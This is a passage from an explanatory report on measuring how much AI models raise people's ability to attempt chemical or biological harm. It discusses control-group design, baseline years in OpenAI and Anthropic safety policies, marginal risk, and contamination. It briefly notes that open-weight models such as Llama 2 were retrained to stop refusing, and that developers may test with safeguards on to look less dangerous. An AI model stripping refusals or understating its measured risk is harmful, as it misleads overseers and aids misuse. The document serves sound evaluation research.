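A list of permitted resources shows what the control group could use, but not how well its members could use it. Two control groups might both have web search, but one gets an afternoon on a slow, locked-down laptop while the other gets a week, a library login and a bonus for good work. Participants who lack time, tools or motivation can score artificially low and make the model look riskier than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of the same problem in human comparison groups for benchmarks.

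Giving both arms the same poor conditions doesn't solve the problem if those conditions hinder people without the model more than people with it, as missing tools do.

### Too little time

Suppose 20% of the control arm can finish a task within two hours and 40% within eight. With the model, the figures are 45% and 50%. An experiment with a two-hour limit would find an uplift of 25 percentage points, and one with an eight-hour limit would find 10. The model mainly saves time, and the shorter limit counts that saving as extra successes. The smaller figure is a better guide to how much the model would help an attacker who has months.

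Timestamps can show whether the control arm had too little time. Researchers can plot the share of the arm that has finished against hours worked, and if the curve is still climbing at the cut-off, the limit was too short. A flat curve suggests the limit was long enough only if people were still working, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging active and idle time separately.

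A pilot can help set the time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report both the limit and how long participants actually spent, but readers often don't know even the limit. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers' reports leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week.

### Paywalls and poor searching

A control participant who finds the right article but can read only its summary has to look for a substitute. A participant with the model can ask it a question instead, and the model may have learned the same material from other texts. This disadvantage would appear in browser histories as a string of very short visits to publishers' pages, and researchers could ask in an exit survey what people wanted to read but couldn't. In a pilot, they could give some control participants a university library login and see whether their scores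 rise.

Random assignment spreads poor searchers evenly between the arms, but the model can do much of the searching for those in the treatment arm, so poor search skills mostly hurt the control arm. Researchers could test these skills before assignment by asking everyone to find a few obscure facts online. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend measuring people's AI skills and subject knowledge at that stage, but their list doesn't include web search skills.

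Researchers seem to worry more about underuse of tools in the treatment arm than in the control arm. Many practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that people with AI often use it less than the researchers expected, and some studies offer training for this reason. People in the control arm can underuse a search engine too. A log might show that someone pasted the task into the search box, opened the first result and stopped.

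If uplift is much larger among poor searchers than good ones, the average will overstate what the model adds for people who search well. But small studies will rarely have enough participants to detect this difference. The *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself.

### Unequal training and interfaces

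A lesson in using AI can also teach the subject of the test, for example if its practice questions come from the same field. If only the treatment arm attends, what it learns about the subject will raise its score, and the increase will look like uplift from AI. A short subject test before and after the lesson would show whether the lesson taught the subject.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests avoiding this by training both arms to use AI, as OpenAI and Active Site did. The control arm might benefit more from an equally long lesson in web search, provided that neither lesson covers the subject being tested.

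Software that blocks AI tools can also make the interfaces unequal, because it may slow the control arm's browser or break ordinary pages. Researchers could check for this in a pilot by asking both groups to copy a few facts from a given web page into the answer form. A model would barely help with that task, so any large difference in speed would probably come from the interface.

A poor browser for the control group can inflate measured uplift, but sometimes the treatment group has the worse interface, which can hide uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that early volunteers at Los Alamos found the voice-and-video version of ChatGPT distracting, and that some disliked its voice or struggled to position the camera.

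### Low pay and discouragement

Weak incentives may hurt the control arm more than the treatment arm, as may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives can dramatically affect performance. It recommends appropriate hourly pay and bonuses for reaching milestones, because the attackers researchers want to model are often highly motivated.

The most direct way to check for distortion from weak incentives is a pilot that randomly assigns bonuses in both arms. If a bonus raises the control arm's success rate from 10% to 18% and the treatment arm's from 25% to 27%, uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 9, so weak incentives accounted for 6 of the original 15 points. Asking people to rate their own effort is cheaper but less reliable, since few will admit to slacking in a paid study. But bonuses also give control participants a reason to use AI secretly.

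Control participants, even well-paid ones, may try less hard when they learn that they won't get the AI, because they feel they have missed out. The *Principles and Guidelines* call this "resentful demoralization", and it inflates the measured uplift. Others may try harder to prove that they can manage without AI. This "compensatory rivalry" shrinks the measured uplift, and it is difficult to predict which reaction will dominate.

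Drug trials deal with this by giving the control group a dummy pill, but it is hard to hide from people whether they are talking to a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues say researchers can either try to remove the effects of people's expectations or treat them as part of how people really use AI. The second option makes sense for the treatment arm, since people's faith in a chatbot may also affect how they use it outside a study. It makes much less sense for the control arm, where people may be discouraged because they were randomly assigned to go without the chatbot. Nobody would feel that discouragement in the counterfactual, where the developer never releases the model.

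Surveying motivation before and after assignment would help detect discouragement, as would comparing attendance and active working time between arms. In the Active Site trial, 84% of the control arm and 83% of the treatment arm attended at least 35 sessions, so there is little sign that discouragement kept people away.

People who drop out of a study can distort the result in either direction. Suppose three people in a control arm of ten would succeed, and five of the other seven quit. If the researchers count only those who stayed, the success rate is 60% rather than 30%, and uplift looks smaller than it is. The *Principles and Guidelines* give a similar example, in which the control participants who struggle most drop out, but claim that this would inflate the effect of AI. It would actually make the effect look smaller, because the remaining control group is stronger.

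Counting the five as failures gives the correct 30% here. But it would make the control arm look too weak if some of them had quit because they were disappointed and would have succeeded had they stayed. Researchers therefore need to record why people leave each arm as well as how many do.

### Choosing a task that the control arm will fail

Researchers can also weaken a control arm without limiting its resources, by choosing a task its members can't do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends such tasks to avoid a ceiling effect. Because finding a realistic task that is hard enough would take a lot of testing, it suggests adding obstacles to an easier one. Besides a short time limit, its examples include missing supplies and mislabelled samples, which "might be hard to diagnose" without AI.

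Researchers have a sound reason for using this criterion, but it is risky. If they choose an obstacle because people need AI to get past it, they partly determine the result in advance.

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Obstacle | 10% | 45% | 35 points |

If everyone in the experiment faces the obstacle, the measured uplift is 35 points. If only one in ten real attempts would run into it, the average uplift outside the experiment is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 35 = 8 points. The 35-point figure is correct for people who meet the obstacle, but it greatly overstates the 5-point uplift for everyone else.

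The designer needs some idea of how common each obstacle in the experiment is. A lone attacker with little money could plausibly lack supplies, but samples that a researcher has deliberately mislabelled are harder to justify. It would be fairer to watch novices work without AI, record what goes wrong, and choose obstacles from that record before anyone has tried them on the model.

Reusing pilot results as control data can also create false uplift. Suppose a team tries out 20 tasks on five control participants each, and 30% of people can do any given task, with or without the model. On about three of the tasks, all five participants will fail by chance (0.7⁵ is roughly 0.17, and 20 × 0.17 is 3.4). If the team keeps only those tasks and uses the pilot results as its control data, it will compare a control rate of 0% with a treatment rate of about 30%, and a useless model will appear to add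 30 points. The uplift would disappear with new control participants. Researchers can use a pilot to choose a task, but they should not reuse its scores.

New participants won't help if the team picks tasks on which the model really does better than usual. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model adds 30 points to the success rate on two of them and nothing on the rest. A study of those two steps would correctly measure an uplift of 30 points, although the average across all ten is 6. A developer looking for reassurance could study one of the other eight and truthfully report no uplift. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees makes the related point that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

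*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to disclose how they chose the task and whether they consulted specialists. It would also help to know how many tasks they tried and dropped. Some interviewees suggested shared libraries of tasks, which would leave each team less room to pick a flattering one. Paskov and colleagues warn, however, that researchers might then choose tasks that are easy to measure over tasks that matter.

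### Weak baselines in computational physics

Researchers in other fields have checked how often published comparisons were unfair. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews attempts to use machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe things like the flow of air over a wing. Conventional programs already solve these equations, so the main attraction of machine learning is speed. The conventional program serves as the control group.

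McGreivy and Hakim judged each comparison by two rules. The conventional program had to be efficient for the problem, and the two methods had to be equally accurate or take equally long. The second rule matters because most conventional programs can run faster by giving up some accuracy. Without it, a researcher could make a program look many times faster than itself by comparing a less accurate run with a more accurate one.

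McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared speeds, 76 of which claimed that machine learning did better. Sixty of those 76 (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison, even though McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. Nine of the ten most cited articles on their list had a weak baseline. Articles with a fair comparison tended to report smaller gains.

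McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger conventional program. In nine cases it was at least 100 times faster than the program in the original article, and in seven it beat the machine learning method, reversing the original result.

The ten cases came mainly from highly cited articles on simpler forms of the equations, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The review covered only equations related to fluids, and it left out a popular machine learning technique known to be slow at this task. The ratings also depend partly on McGreivy and Hakim's view of which conventional programs are efficient. The repeated comparisons are stronger evidence than the ratings because they show how results change when the baseline does.

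### Sponsored trials of antipsychotic drugs

The best-known medical example comes from drug companies that tested their products against each other's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs, 33 of them funded by drug companies. For 30 of the sponsored trials, two doctors read the abstract with the drug names and doses hidden and judged which drug had done better. In 27 of the 30 (90%), they chose the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had funded them.

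Two members of the team, who knew which company had sponsored each trial, then read the full reports and looked for possible causes. Some trials capped olanzapine below its most effective dose. Others allowed risperidone at doses high enough to cause more side effects without working any better. A comparator can therefore be weak because its dose is too high or too low. Similarly, a control group that receives a thousand pages of manuals and two hours to read them might be hindered by having too much material. Reports also seldom said whether the trial had excluded patients for whom the older drug had already failed.

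Heres and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative and say they have no proof that the doses, or anything else they found, changed the results. Later work by some of the same researchers supports that caution. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009) pooled the scores from 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants instead of relying on the abstracts' conclusions. Sponsorship had no significant effect on the scores, with one exception, and leaving out the sponsored trials didn't change the findings. Sponsors apparently influenced mainly which results the abstracts emphasised.

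The exception was the comparison of clozapine with risperidone. Clozapine was not significantly better across all the trials, but in the two with average clozapine doses above 400 milligrams a day, it was better by 6.6 points on the main symptom scale (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.5). The other trials may have missed this advantage because they underdosed clozapine. But results in this comparison also differed by about 6 points depending on the sponsor, and with so few trials it is hard to separate the two explanations. Across all the drugs, the meta-analysis found no significant effect of dose.

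### How far these cases apply to uplift

The physics review shows that weak baselines can be common in a published literature and can make a new method look better than the existing one when it is worse. The drug trials are weaker evidence for this, because most of the sponsors' advantage disappeared once researchers looked at the scores. We can't tell from either case how many uplift experiments have a weak control arm, or how many points a weak arm adds to the measured uplift. It would be a mistake to apply the physics review's 79% figure to uplift experiments, because their control groups are people with a search engine, who have little in common with the equation solvers used as baselines in physics.

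A weak control arm may also be harder to correct than a weak computer program. McGreivy and Hakim could run a better program themselves, but anyone who doubts the control arm of an uplift experiment has to recruit new people and repeat the experiment.

The reassuring result from the drug trials may not apply to uplift experiments either. The meta-analysis excluded trials in which everyone knew who was taking which drug, because the same researchers had previously found that such trials favoured the sponsor. Participants in an uplift experiment almost always know whether they have the model. Researchers can hide this from the people who mark the work, but control participants may still be discouraged and make less effort.

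### Who gains from a high or low result

Each drug company wanted its own product to win, but the preferred result of an uplift experiment depends on its purpose. A vendor who sells an AI assistant to offices wants a large uplift, which a weak control arm helps to produce. If the same company tests whether its model could help someone build a weapon, a large uplift may force it to delay the release or pay for stronger safeguards. It might then be tempted to give the control arm generous help, choose a task that most people can do without AI, or give the treatment arm a model that keeps refusing requests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that developers sometimes report only tests with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them.

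A safety evaluator may be tempted in the opposite direction. Exaggerating a danger can seem more forgivable than missing one, and a dramatic result attracts more attention than a finding of no effect. An evaluator could accept a weak control group for these reasons without meaning to mislead anyone. But the *Principles and Guidelines* warn that overestimating what AI can do erodes trust, while underestimating it leads to complacency and too little spending on safety.

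These motives are a reason to check a study's design, not evidence that anyone has rigged one. Checking is harder when researchers depend on the company whose model they are testing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* discloses that Los Alamos paid for its pilot from its own research funds, but that OpenAI supplied the models and two OpenAI staff gave technical help. The *Principles and Guidelines* ask researchers to disclose support from a developer, including free access to a model, because it could subtly affect which tasks they choose and what they report.

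Developers may also have a say in whether a study is published. According to one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, researchers can secure the right to publish in a contract, but whether they get such terms may depend on how much they need the developer. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, nine were public and four were under review. The other three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether they found more or less uplift than the published studies.

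## Should the control group have the AI models that already exist?

An older AI model is the closest substitute for a new one, so withholding it from the control group can inflate uplift more than withholding a textbook or a search engine. If the new model can do everything the older one can, only the control group loses help when researchers take the older one away. The study then overstates what the new model adds by the older model's entire uplift.

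Withholding existing AI models from the control group is an error if the study measures what a new model adds, but not if it measures the total effect of AI.

### One model, three baselines

If 2% of people complete a difficult task without AI, and each of ten successive AI releases multiplies the success rate by 1.2, then 2.4% succeed with the first model, about 2.9% with the second and 12.4% with the tenth (2% × 1.2¹⁰). The table shows three ways to measure the uplift from the tenth model, assuming that people who have this model gain nothing from also having the older ones.

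| What the control group has | Control success rate | Uplift from the tenth model | Ratio | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI chat models | 2.0% | 10.4 points | 6.2 | Total change since AI arrived |
| The tools of a fixed year, when the fifth model was the newest | 5.0% | 7.4 points | 2.5 | Progress from that year towards a fixed threshold |
| Everything public today, including the ninth model | 10.3% | 2.1 points | 1.2 | What this release adds |

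All three results are correct and describe the same model. A developer that published only the last row could call its model a modest improvement, and a critic who cited the first row could say the model makes success six times as likely.

The first two baselines are the same unless the fixed year falls after the release of the first AI chat models, in which case the control group has some AI.

Even if a study uses an old baseline, both groups need the web from the same year. Otherwise, years of improvements in databases, videos and software would count as uplift from the model.

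### The years in developers' safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written fixed years into their safety policies, but not the same year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities the company tracks and when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This baseline excludes AI chat models, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The word "unlimited" also implies that the control group should have more than five hours and a search engine.

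OpenAI uses five criteria to decide whether to track a danger at all. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools (again, for example, those available in 2021) and without frontier AI. OpenAI says these criteria drew partly on a similar framework from Meta. For AI that speeds up AI research, however, OpenAI uses its own researchers' productivity in 2024 as the comparison.

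Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compared full access to a model with "2023-level online resources". The aim was to judge how much the model could help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if they had funding and up to a year to spend. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that it wanted to measure risk relative to the world of 2023 to see how much risk current models were creating, but concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice. In Anthropic's own trials, the control group had basic internet resources and at most two days, far short of a funded year of work.

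The 2025 wording also leaves it unclear whether the control group may use AI models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both public by the spring of 2023, so "2023-level online resources" could include them.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, removes the doubt about one threshold but creates a new doubt about another. It has separate thresholds for existing and novel kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The novel-weapons threshold, mentioned earlier for AI that can substitute for scarce experts, concerns work for which a well-resourced team would "otherwise" need one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives an example of what "otherwise" means, a world "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023", so this baseline includes AI. The threshold for existing kinds of weapons, which covers people with basic technical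 backgrounds, no longer names a year.

| Threshold | Point of comparison |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: novices and known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, 2025: speeding up AI research | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2025: people with basic scientific training | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic, 2026: people with basic technical training | No year named |
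| Anthropic, 2026: expert teams and novel weapons | Best AI models of 2023, given as an example |

The choice of baseline year can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Neither company attaches a number to words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", but suppose both required the success rate to triple. In the ten-release example, the last model would be well over the threshold if the baseline year came before AI chat models (a ratio of 6.2) and under it if the fifth model was already available in the baseline year (2.5).

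Dropping the year also lets an evaluator read "significantly help" as help beyond what people have now, and the threshold would then become harder to reach each time public models improved. This has little practical effect for now, because Anthropic plans to keep or strengthen its existing protections against this kind of misuse. It would matter more to a developer that had no such protections yet and wanted to know whether it had to add them.

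OpenAI's 2021 baseline may not last. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

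That threshold avoids the baseline problem. It depends on whether a model, given suitable tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testing this doesn't require a control group, and a competitor's release can't change the result. The approach works when the model can do the whole job itself, but not when it advises a person at a laboratory bench, because the person might have succeeded anyway.

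### The case for counting what is already public

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what exists without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the 2024 paper that criticized the hackathon study for lacking a comparison, argues for judging open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models and older technology such as web search. It concludes that the research of the time was not good enough to assess marginal risk for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

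The argument is most convincing for a weak model released late. Suppose 6% of people succeed at the task in the earlier example with a small company's new model, when 10.3% already succeed with public models. Compared with the 2% who succeed without AI, the new model triples the success rate and might cross a fixed threshold. But withholding it would not prevent harm, since anyone who wanted to do harm would use a better model. Once the first public model crosses a threshold whose baseline comes from an earlier year, nearly every later model will cross it too, and developers can no longer use it to identify which releases matter.

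Both companies accept part of this argument, but they apply it to safeguards, not to capability thresholds. OpenAI measures biological capability against a 2021 baseline but allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It may do so only if it announces the change, the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

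Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar footnote. If a competitor passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

The 2026 version turns the footnote into a procedure. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about how competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own, and explain how this affected the decision. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the outside trust that helps oversee the company must all approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little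 to the risk from other companies' models.

It makes sense to compare against the tools of a fixed year when deciding whether to raise the alarm, and against present-day tools when choosing the response. The first comparison shows whether AI has made something dangerous possible, and the second shows what one company can still do about it.

However, Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as taking into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so which systems count depends on the word "unavoidably". A model that anyone can already download poses an unavoidable risk in this sense, but one that a competitor is about to release may not.

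Suppose two developers finish equally good models in the same week. Without either model, 2% of people would succeed at some attack, and with one or both, 12% would. If each developer includes the other's model in its baseline, each correctly calculates that its own release adds nothing. Both then release their models, and the success rate rises by 10 percentage points, which neither developer attributes to its own release. But if each would have held back had the other done so, both were wrong to assume that the other's model would be available whatever they did.

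### How small steps add up

The same thing can happen over time with a single developer. In the ten-release example, each release raises the success rate by a factor of 1.2. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards when a model doubles the success rate. Every release falls well short of that threshold when compared with the previous model, but compared with a world without AI, the fourth release exceeds it (1.2⁴ is about 2.07), and by the tenth the success rate is about six times as high. This is the "boiling frog" problem from the interviews by Paskov and colleagues.

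Real progress is less regular, and a success rate can't keep growing by a fifth for ever, since at this pace it would pass 100% with the 22nd release. But the argument requires only a series of small gains, which don't have to be equal.

Small gains are almost impossible to detect in experiments, which makes the problem worse. Researchers would need more than 16,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 2% to 2.4%. They would need about 2,900 per arm for the last step, from 10.3% to 12.4%, but only about 75 for the total change, from 2% to 12.4%, which is roughly the size of each arm in the Active Site trial. These figures use the formula applied earlier to that trial, with a one-sided test.

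A developer that tests each model against its predecessor with groups of that size would therefore probably report no significant uplift most of the time. Readers would be badly wrong to take those reports as evidence that nothing had changed.

Multiplying the published ratios together gives an imprecise estimate of the total. Suppose every trial is much larger and estimates its ratio at 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.8. The product of the ten estimates is still 6.2, but if their errors are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 22. Comparing the newest model directly with no AI in a single trial would give a far more precise estimate with far fewer people.

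Some thresholds set the limit relative to a world without AI. According to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with government guidance, an early, tentative Anthropic threshold required the risk of AI misuse to be roughly equal to the risk of misuse without AI. Such a limit does not rise when competitors release stronger models, but applying it requires estimating how likely a catastrophe would be without AI, which is harder than measuring a control group's success rate.

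Fixed baselines also have a weakness that no policy can remove, because the people change. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues pointed out that repeating a study with the same group six months later would give different results, partly because people become more familiar with language models. Greater skill with AI raises the treatment group's scores even if the model stays the same. The control group may change too. Someone who has relied on chatbots for three years might be worse at searching the web than they were in 2021, and would then be a poor stand-in for people of that time. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

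### Models that last and models that can be withdrawn

"Everything public today" includes both open-weight and hosted AI models, which belong in a baseline for different reasons. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can make it refuse certain requests, ban users or withdraw it.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that decisions to release weights are often irreversible. Users can also retrain such a model to stop refusing harmful requests, as Gopal and colleagues did with Llama 2 for their hackathon. A study of misuse should therefore assume that next year's attackers will still have today's open-weight models, in versions that don't refuse.

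Hosted models are less dependable. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cybersecurity experiment when the publicly available models changed. The "same exact model" began refusing far more requests, and the team could not access the earlier version. If a control group had been using that model, its tools would have become worse halfway through the study, and measured uplift might have risen even though the model under test had not improved.

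The difference between hosted and open-weight models matters most to a developer that is thinking of publishing weights. Such a developer should compare its model with other open-weight models, because only they are sure to remain available. It might argue that its model adds little because a competitor's hosted model already answers the same dangerous questions, but the competitor could fix its safeguards a month later, and the published weights would still be available.

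How far open-weight models lag behind a hosted model affects how long the hosted model's uplift lasts. Imagine that 1,000 people a year attempt something harmful, and that a new hosted model whose safeguards fail raises their success rate by 2 percentage points over the best open-weight model. If open-weight models catch up after six months, the release causes about 10 extra successes. If they take 18 months, it causes about 30. Once they catch up, attackers could do just as well with an open-weight model, so fixing or withdrawing the hosted one would no longer help.

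This calculation depends on the gap for the specific task. Open-weight models might be a few months behind on a general test of mathematics or programming, while the gap in practical biology could be longer or shorter, for example if a developer had removed dangerous material from its training data. Someone who used the general figure could badly misjudge how long the extra risk would last.

Researchers can also use the gap to choose an older model for the control group. If open-weight models are about a year behind on the relevant task, a leading hosted model from a year ago is a rough substitute for today's best open-weight model, provided that its refusals don't limit how much it helps.

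### Safeguards on or off

Researchers should also report whether the model under test refused dangerous requests, because a model that refuses and an unrestricted copy of it can give very different results. They should report the same for any AI model the control group has. The numbers in this table are invented, and the treatment group always has the control group's model as well as the new one.

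| Existing model in both groups | Success without the new model | With the new model, safeguards on | With the new model, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that refuses | 6% | 7% (+1 point) | 15% (+9 points) |
| Open-weight model without refusals | 10% | 10% (no change) | 16% (+6 points) |

A developer needs to know how much the planned release adds both when its safeguards work and when they don't. If attackers can already use the open-weight model, the release adds nothing as long as its safeguards work, but it adds 6 points if they fail or if someone steals the weights.

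The 9-point result is the easiest to misread because the new model is unrestricted while the older one refuses, so part of the uplift comes from having any model that answers. Replacing the refusing model with the unrestricted open-weight one adds 4 points for people without the new model and 1 for people with it, so the mismatch inflates uplift by 3 points. Someone who can get round the new model's safeguards can probably get round an older model's too, so an estimate of uplift for such a person should use both models with refusals off.

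OpenAI assumes a capable attacker when it plans its capability tests. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its strongest settings, and may retrain the model for the test if it plans to release the weights. It treats the result as a lower bound because people may later find better ways to use the model. Anthropic's 2025 wording, "full model access", suggests a similar assumption.

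Without this information, a low score is hard to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that readers often can't tell whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability, because the testers didn't bring out its full ability, or because they didn't try hard enough to defeat its safeguards. It asks developers to specify the exact version of the model and the safety measures active during the test. Those requirements were written for benchmarks, which test only one model. An uplift experiment with an existing-AI baseline needs the same details for every model that either group could use.

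### Trials with an older model in the control group

Of the studies described so far, only Anthropic's virology trial has a published comparison between people using a new model and people using its predecessor. The researchers gave the other control groups no AI.

Such comparisons are rare partly because they need many participants and are expensive. Timing is also a problem, because the "newest" model may be a generation old by the time researchers have recruited people and run the trial.

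Old hosted models are also hard to keep, because developers update and retire them. A team that wants to use last year's model as a reference baseline may find it changed or unavailable. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and give researchers secure access to stored copies. An open-weight model is a useful alternative, since researchers can save a copy and run exactly the same model five years later.

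Experimenters could also manipulate the result through their choice of older model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a case of companies comparing their models' general abilities with outdated scores from competitors, making the new models look better. A vendor could do the same in an uplift experiment by giving the control group a chatbot that most people have stopped using. A developer worried about a high risk score could instead give the control group a competitor's strongest paid model, which few real attackers may have.

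Researchers could avoid choosing a single baseline by running a trial with three groups. One group would have no AI, another the best existing model, and the third both that model and the new one. In the ten-release example, their success rates would be about 2%, 10% and 12%. About 75 people per group would be enough to show that AI has made a large difference. That would be far too few to show what the newest model adds, but the report could state how uncertain that estimate is, so that readers don't assume the addition is harmless.

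Allowing the control group to use existing AI also makes the study's rules easier to enforce. If the model being tested is unreleased, participants can't get it on their own, whereas anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot in another tab.

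## How is a control group kept away from AI that is built into the web?

A control participant can get help from AI without opening a chatbot, because search engines, office software and many websites now include it. Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, where control participants use AI tools the study forbids, from spillover, where AI reaches them indirectly, for example through a conversation with someone in the treatment arm. One of their interviewees expects more cheating in internet-only trials than in drug trials, because patients in a control group probably can't get the drug.

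Both problems usually make uplift look smaller than it is. A safety team that worries only about restricting its control group too much could therefore miss an error that makes a dangerous model look safe.

### What researchers can block

| Route | Countermeasure | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries in search results | Filters, or a results page without summaries | New features that the filter doesn't recognise |
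| Pages written by AI | A list of checked sites, or archived pages only | Most AI-written text, if people can browse freely |
| Assistants inside ordinary software and websites | Study devices with these features switched off | Assistants that nobody knew about or that arrive in an update |
| Use after hours | A rule against it, and a survey | Anything people do at home and don't admit |
| Advice from treatment participants | Separate rooms, no messaging | Conversations outside the study |

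Filters work best against AI summaries and assistants, but they have to be precise. In the Active Site trial, for example, the researchers let the control arm read the discussion site Reddit but barred Reddit Answers, an AI feature on the site.

AI-written pages are much harder to remove, because nothing reliably marks them. Researchers could limit the control group to pages archived before ChatGPT came out, but this would also remove years of useful human writing and video. AI-written pages are probably the mildest form of contamination, since participants can't ask a page follow-up questions or have it diagnose a particular failure.

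Filters don't cover a participant's own phone at home. A single supervised session avoids this problem, but it can't show what people achieve over weeks. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which longer and more realistic studies are more prone to contamination and spillover.

### What Active Site did

Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and smartphones to work on, with a custom home page as the starting point. Firewalls on both the network and the devices blocked all known AI tools for the control arm, including AI summaries in search results. Each firewall covers a gap in the other, since a network block fails if a phone switches to mobile data and a block on study devices doesn't affect a personal phone.

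The two arms worked in separate rooms, and the bans on messaging and home study applied to both. The control arm was not allowed to use AI for help, even after hours. Monitoring software recorded which applications and websites people used and for how long, but it could not record what they did on their own devices in the evening.

The researchers relied on an exit survey to find out whether control participants had used AI. Of the 76 control participants, 65 said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said they had done so once, and two said they had done so occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving out these four people did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

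The other seven gave no answer. If all of them had used AI, the total would be 11 of 76, or 14%, instead of 5%. Some of the 65 who denied breaking the rule may have broken it, and participants could not report AI-written pages that they didn't recognise as AI-written. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. They also prefer giving people reasons to comply over relying on surveillance alone.

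### Does anyone use a web without AI?

People who search the web today often see an AI summary first unless they take steps to avoid it. A control arm behind Active Site's firewalls therefore searches a version of the web that few people use. Zhang and colleagues required their control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which is closer to ordinary searching because anyone can choose it, though most people probably don't.

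Even with AI filtered out, the web differs from the web of 2021. The remaining pages and videos are newer, and AI wrote some of them. The filtered web may also lack help that people used to get from each other. If a supplier has replaced its support staff with a chatbot, blocking the chatbot leaves the control group with no support from that supplier. If people now take their questions to chatbots instead of forums, there will be fewer recent answers to read. These losses are guesses, but they would make the filtered web less useful than the 2021 web and so inflate the measured uplift. AI-written pages would reduce it.

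A trial could measure the filter's effect by including two control groups, one with the filtered web and one with the unfiltered web. If 30% of the first group and 34% of the second completed the task, built-in AI would have raised the completion rate by about 4 percentage points.

### How contamination dilutes uplift

Suppose 30% of people complete a task with the web alone and 50% complete it when they also have the model. The true uplift is 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of the model, its success rate rises to 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 50% = 35%. The measured uplift is then 50 − 35 = 15 points.

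In general, if a share *c* of the control arm gets the full benefit, and these people gain as much from it as everyone else would:

**measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − c)**

If the same quarter got only half the benefit, the measured uplift would be 17.5 points. A small benefit to every control participant can lower the measured uplift as much as a large benefit to a few. Even if no one cheated, AI summaries would also reduce it to 15 points if they raised every control participant's chance of success by 5 points and didn't help people who already had the model.

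Dilution also makes an effect harder to detect. By the rule of thumb given earlier, detecting a 15-point effect takes about 1.8 times as many people as detecting a 20-point effect.

The loss is larger if the people who cheat have the most to gain. Suppose the model would add 40 points for the quarter who cheat and about 13 for everyone else, which still averages 20. The secret use then raises the control arm's success rate by 10 points instead of 5, so the measured uplift is only 10.

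Dilution alone can't make a benefit look like a harm unless the control arm gains more from secret AI use than the treatment arm gains from open use. It therefore probably doesn't explain the slightly lower completion rate in Active Site's treatment arm.

### Why researchers shouldn't simply remove the cheats

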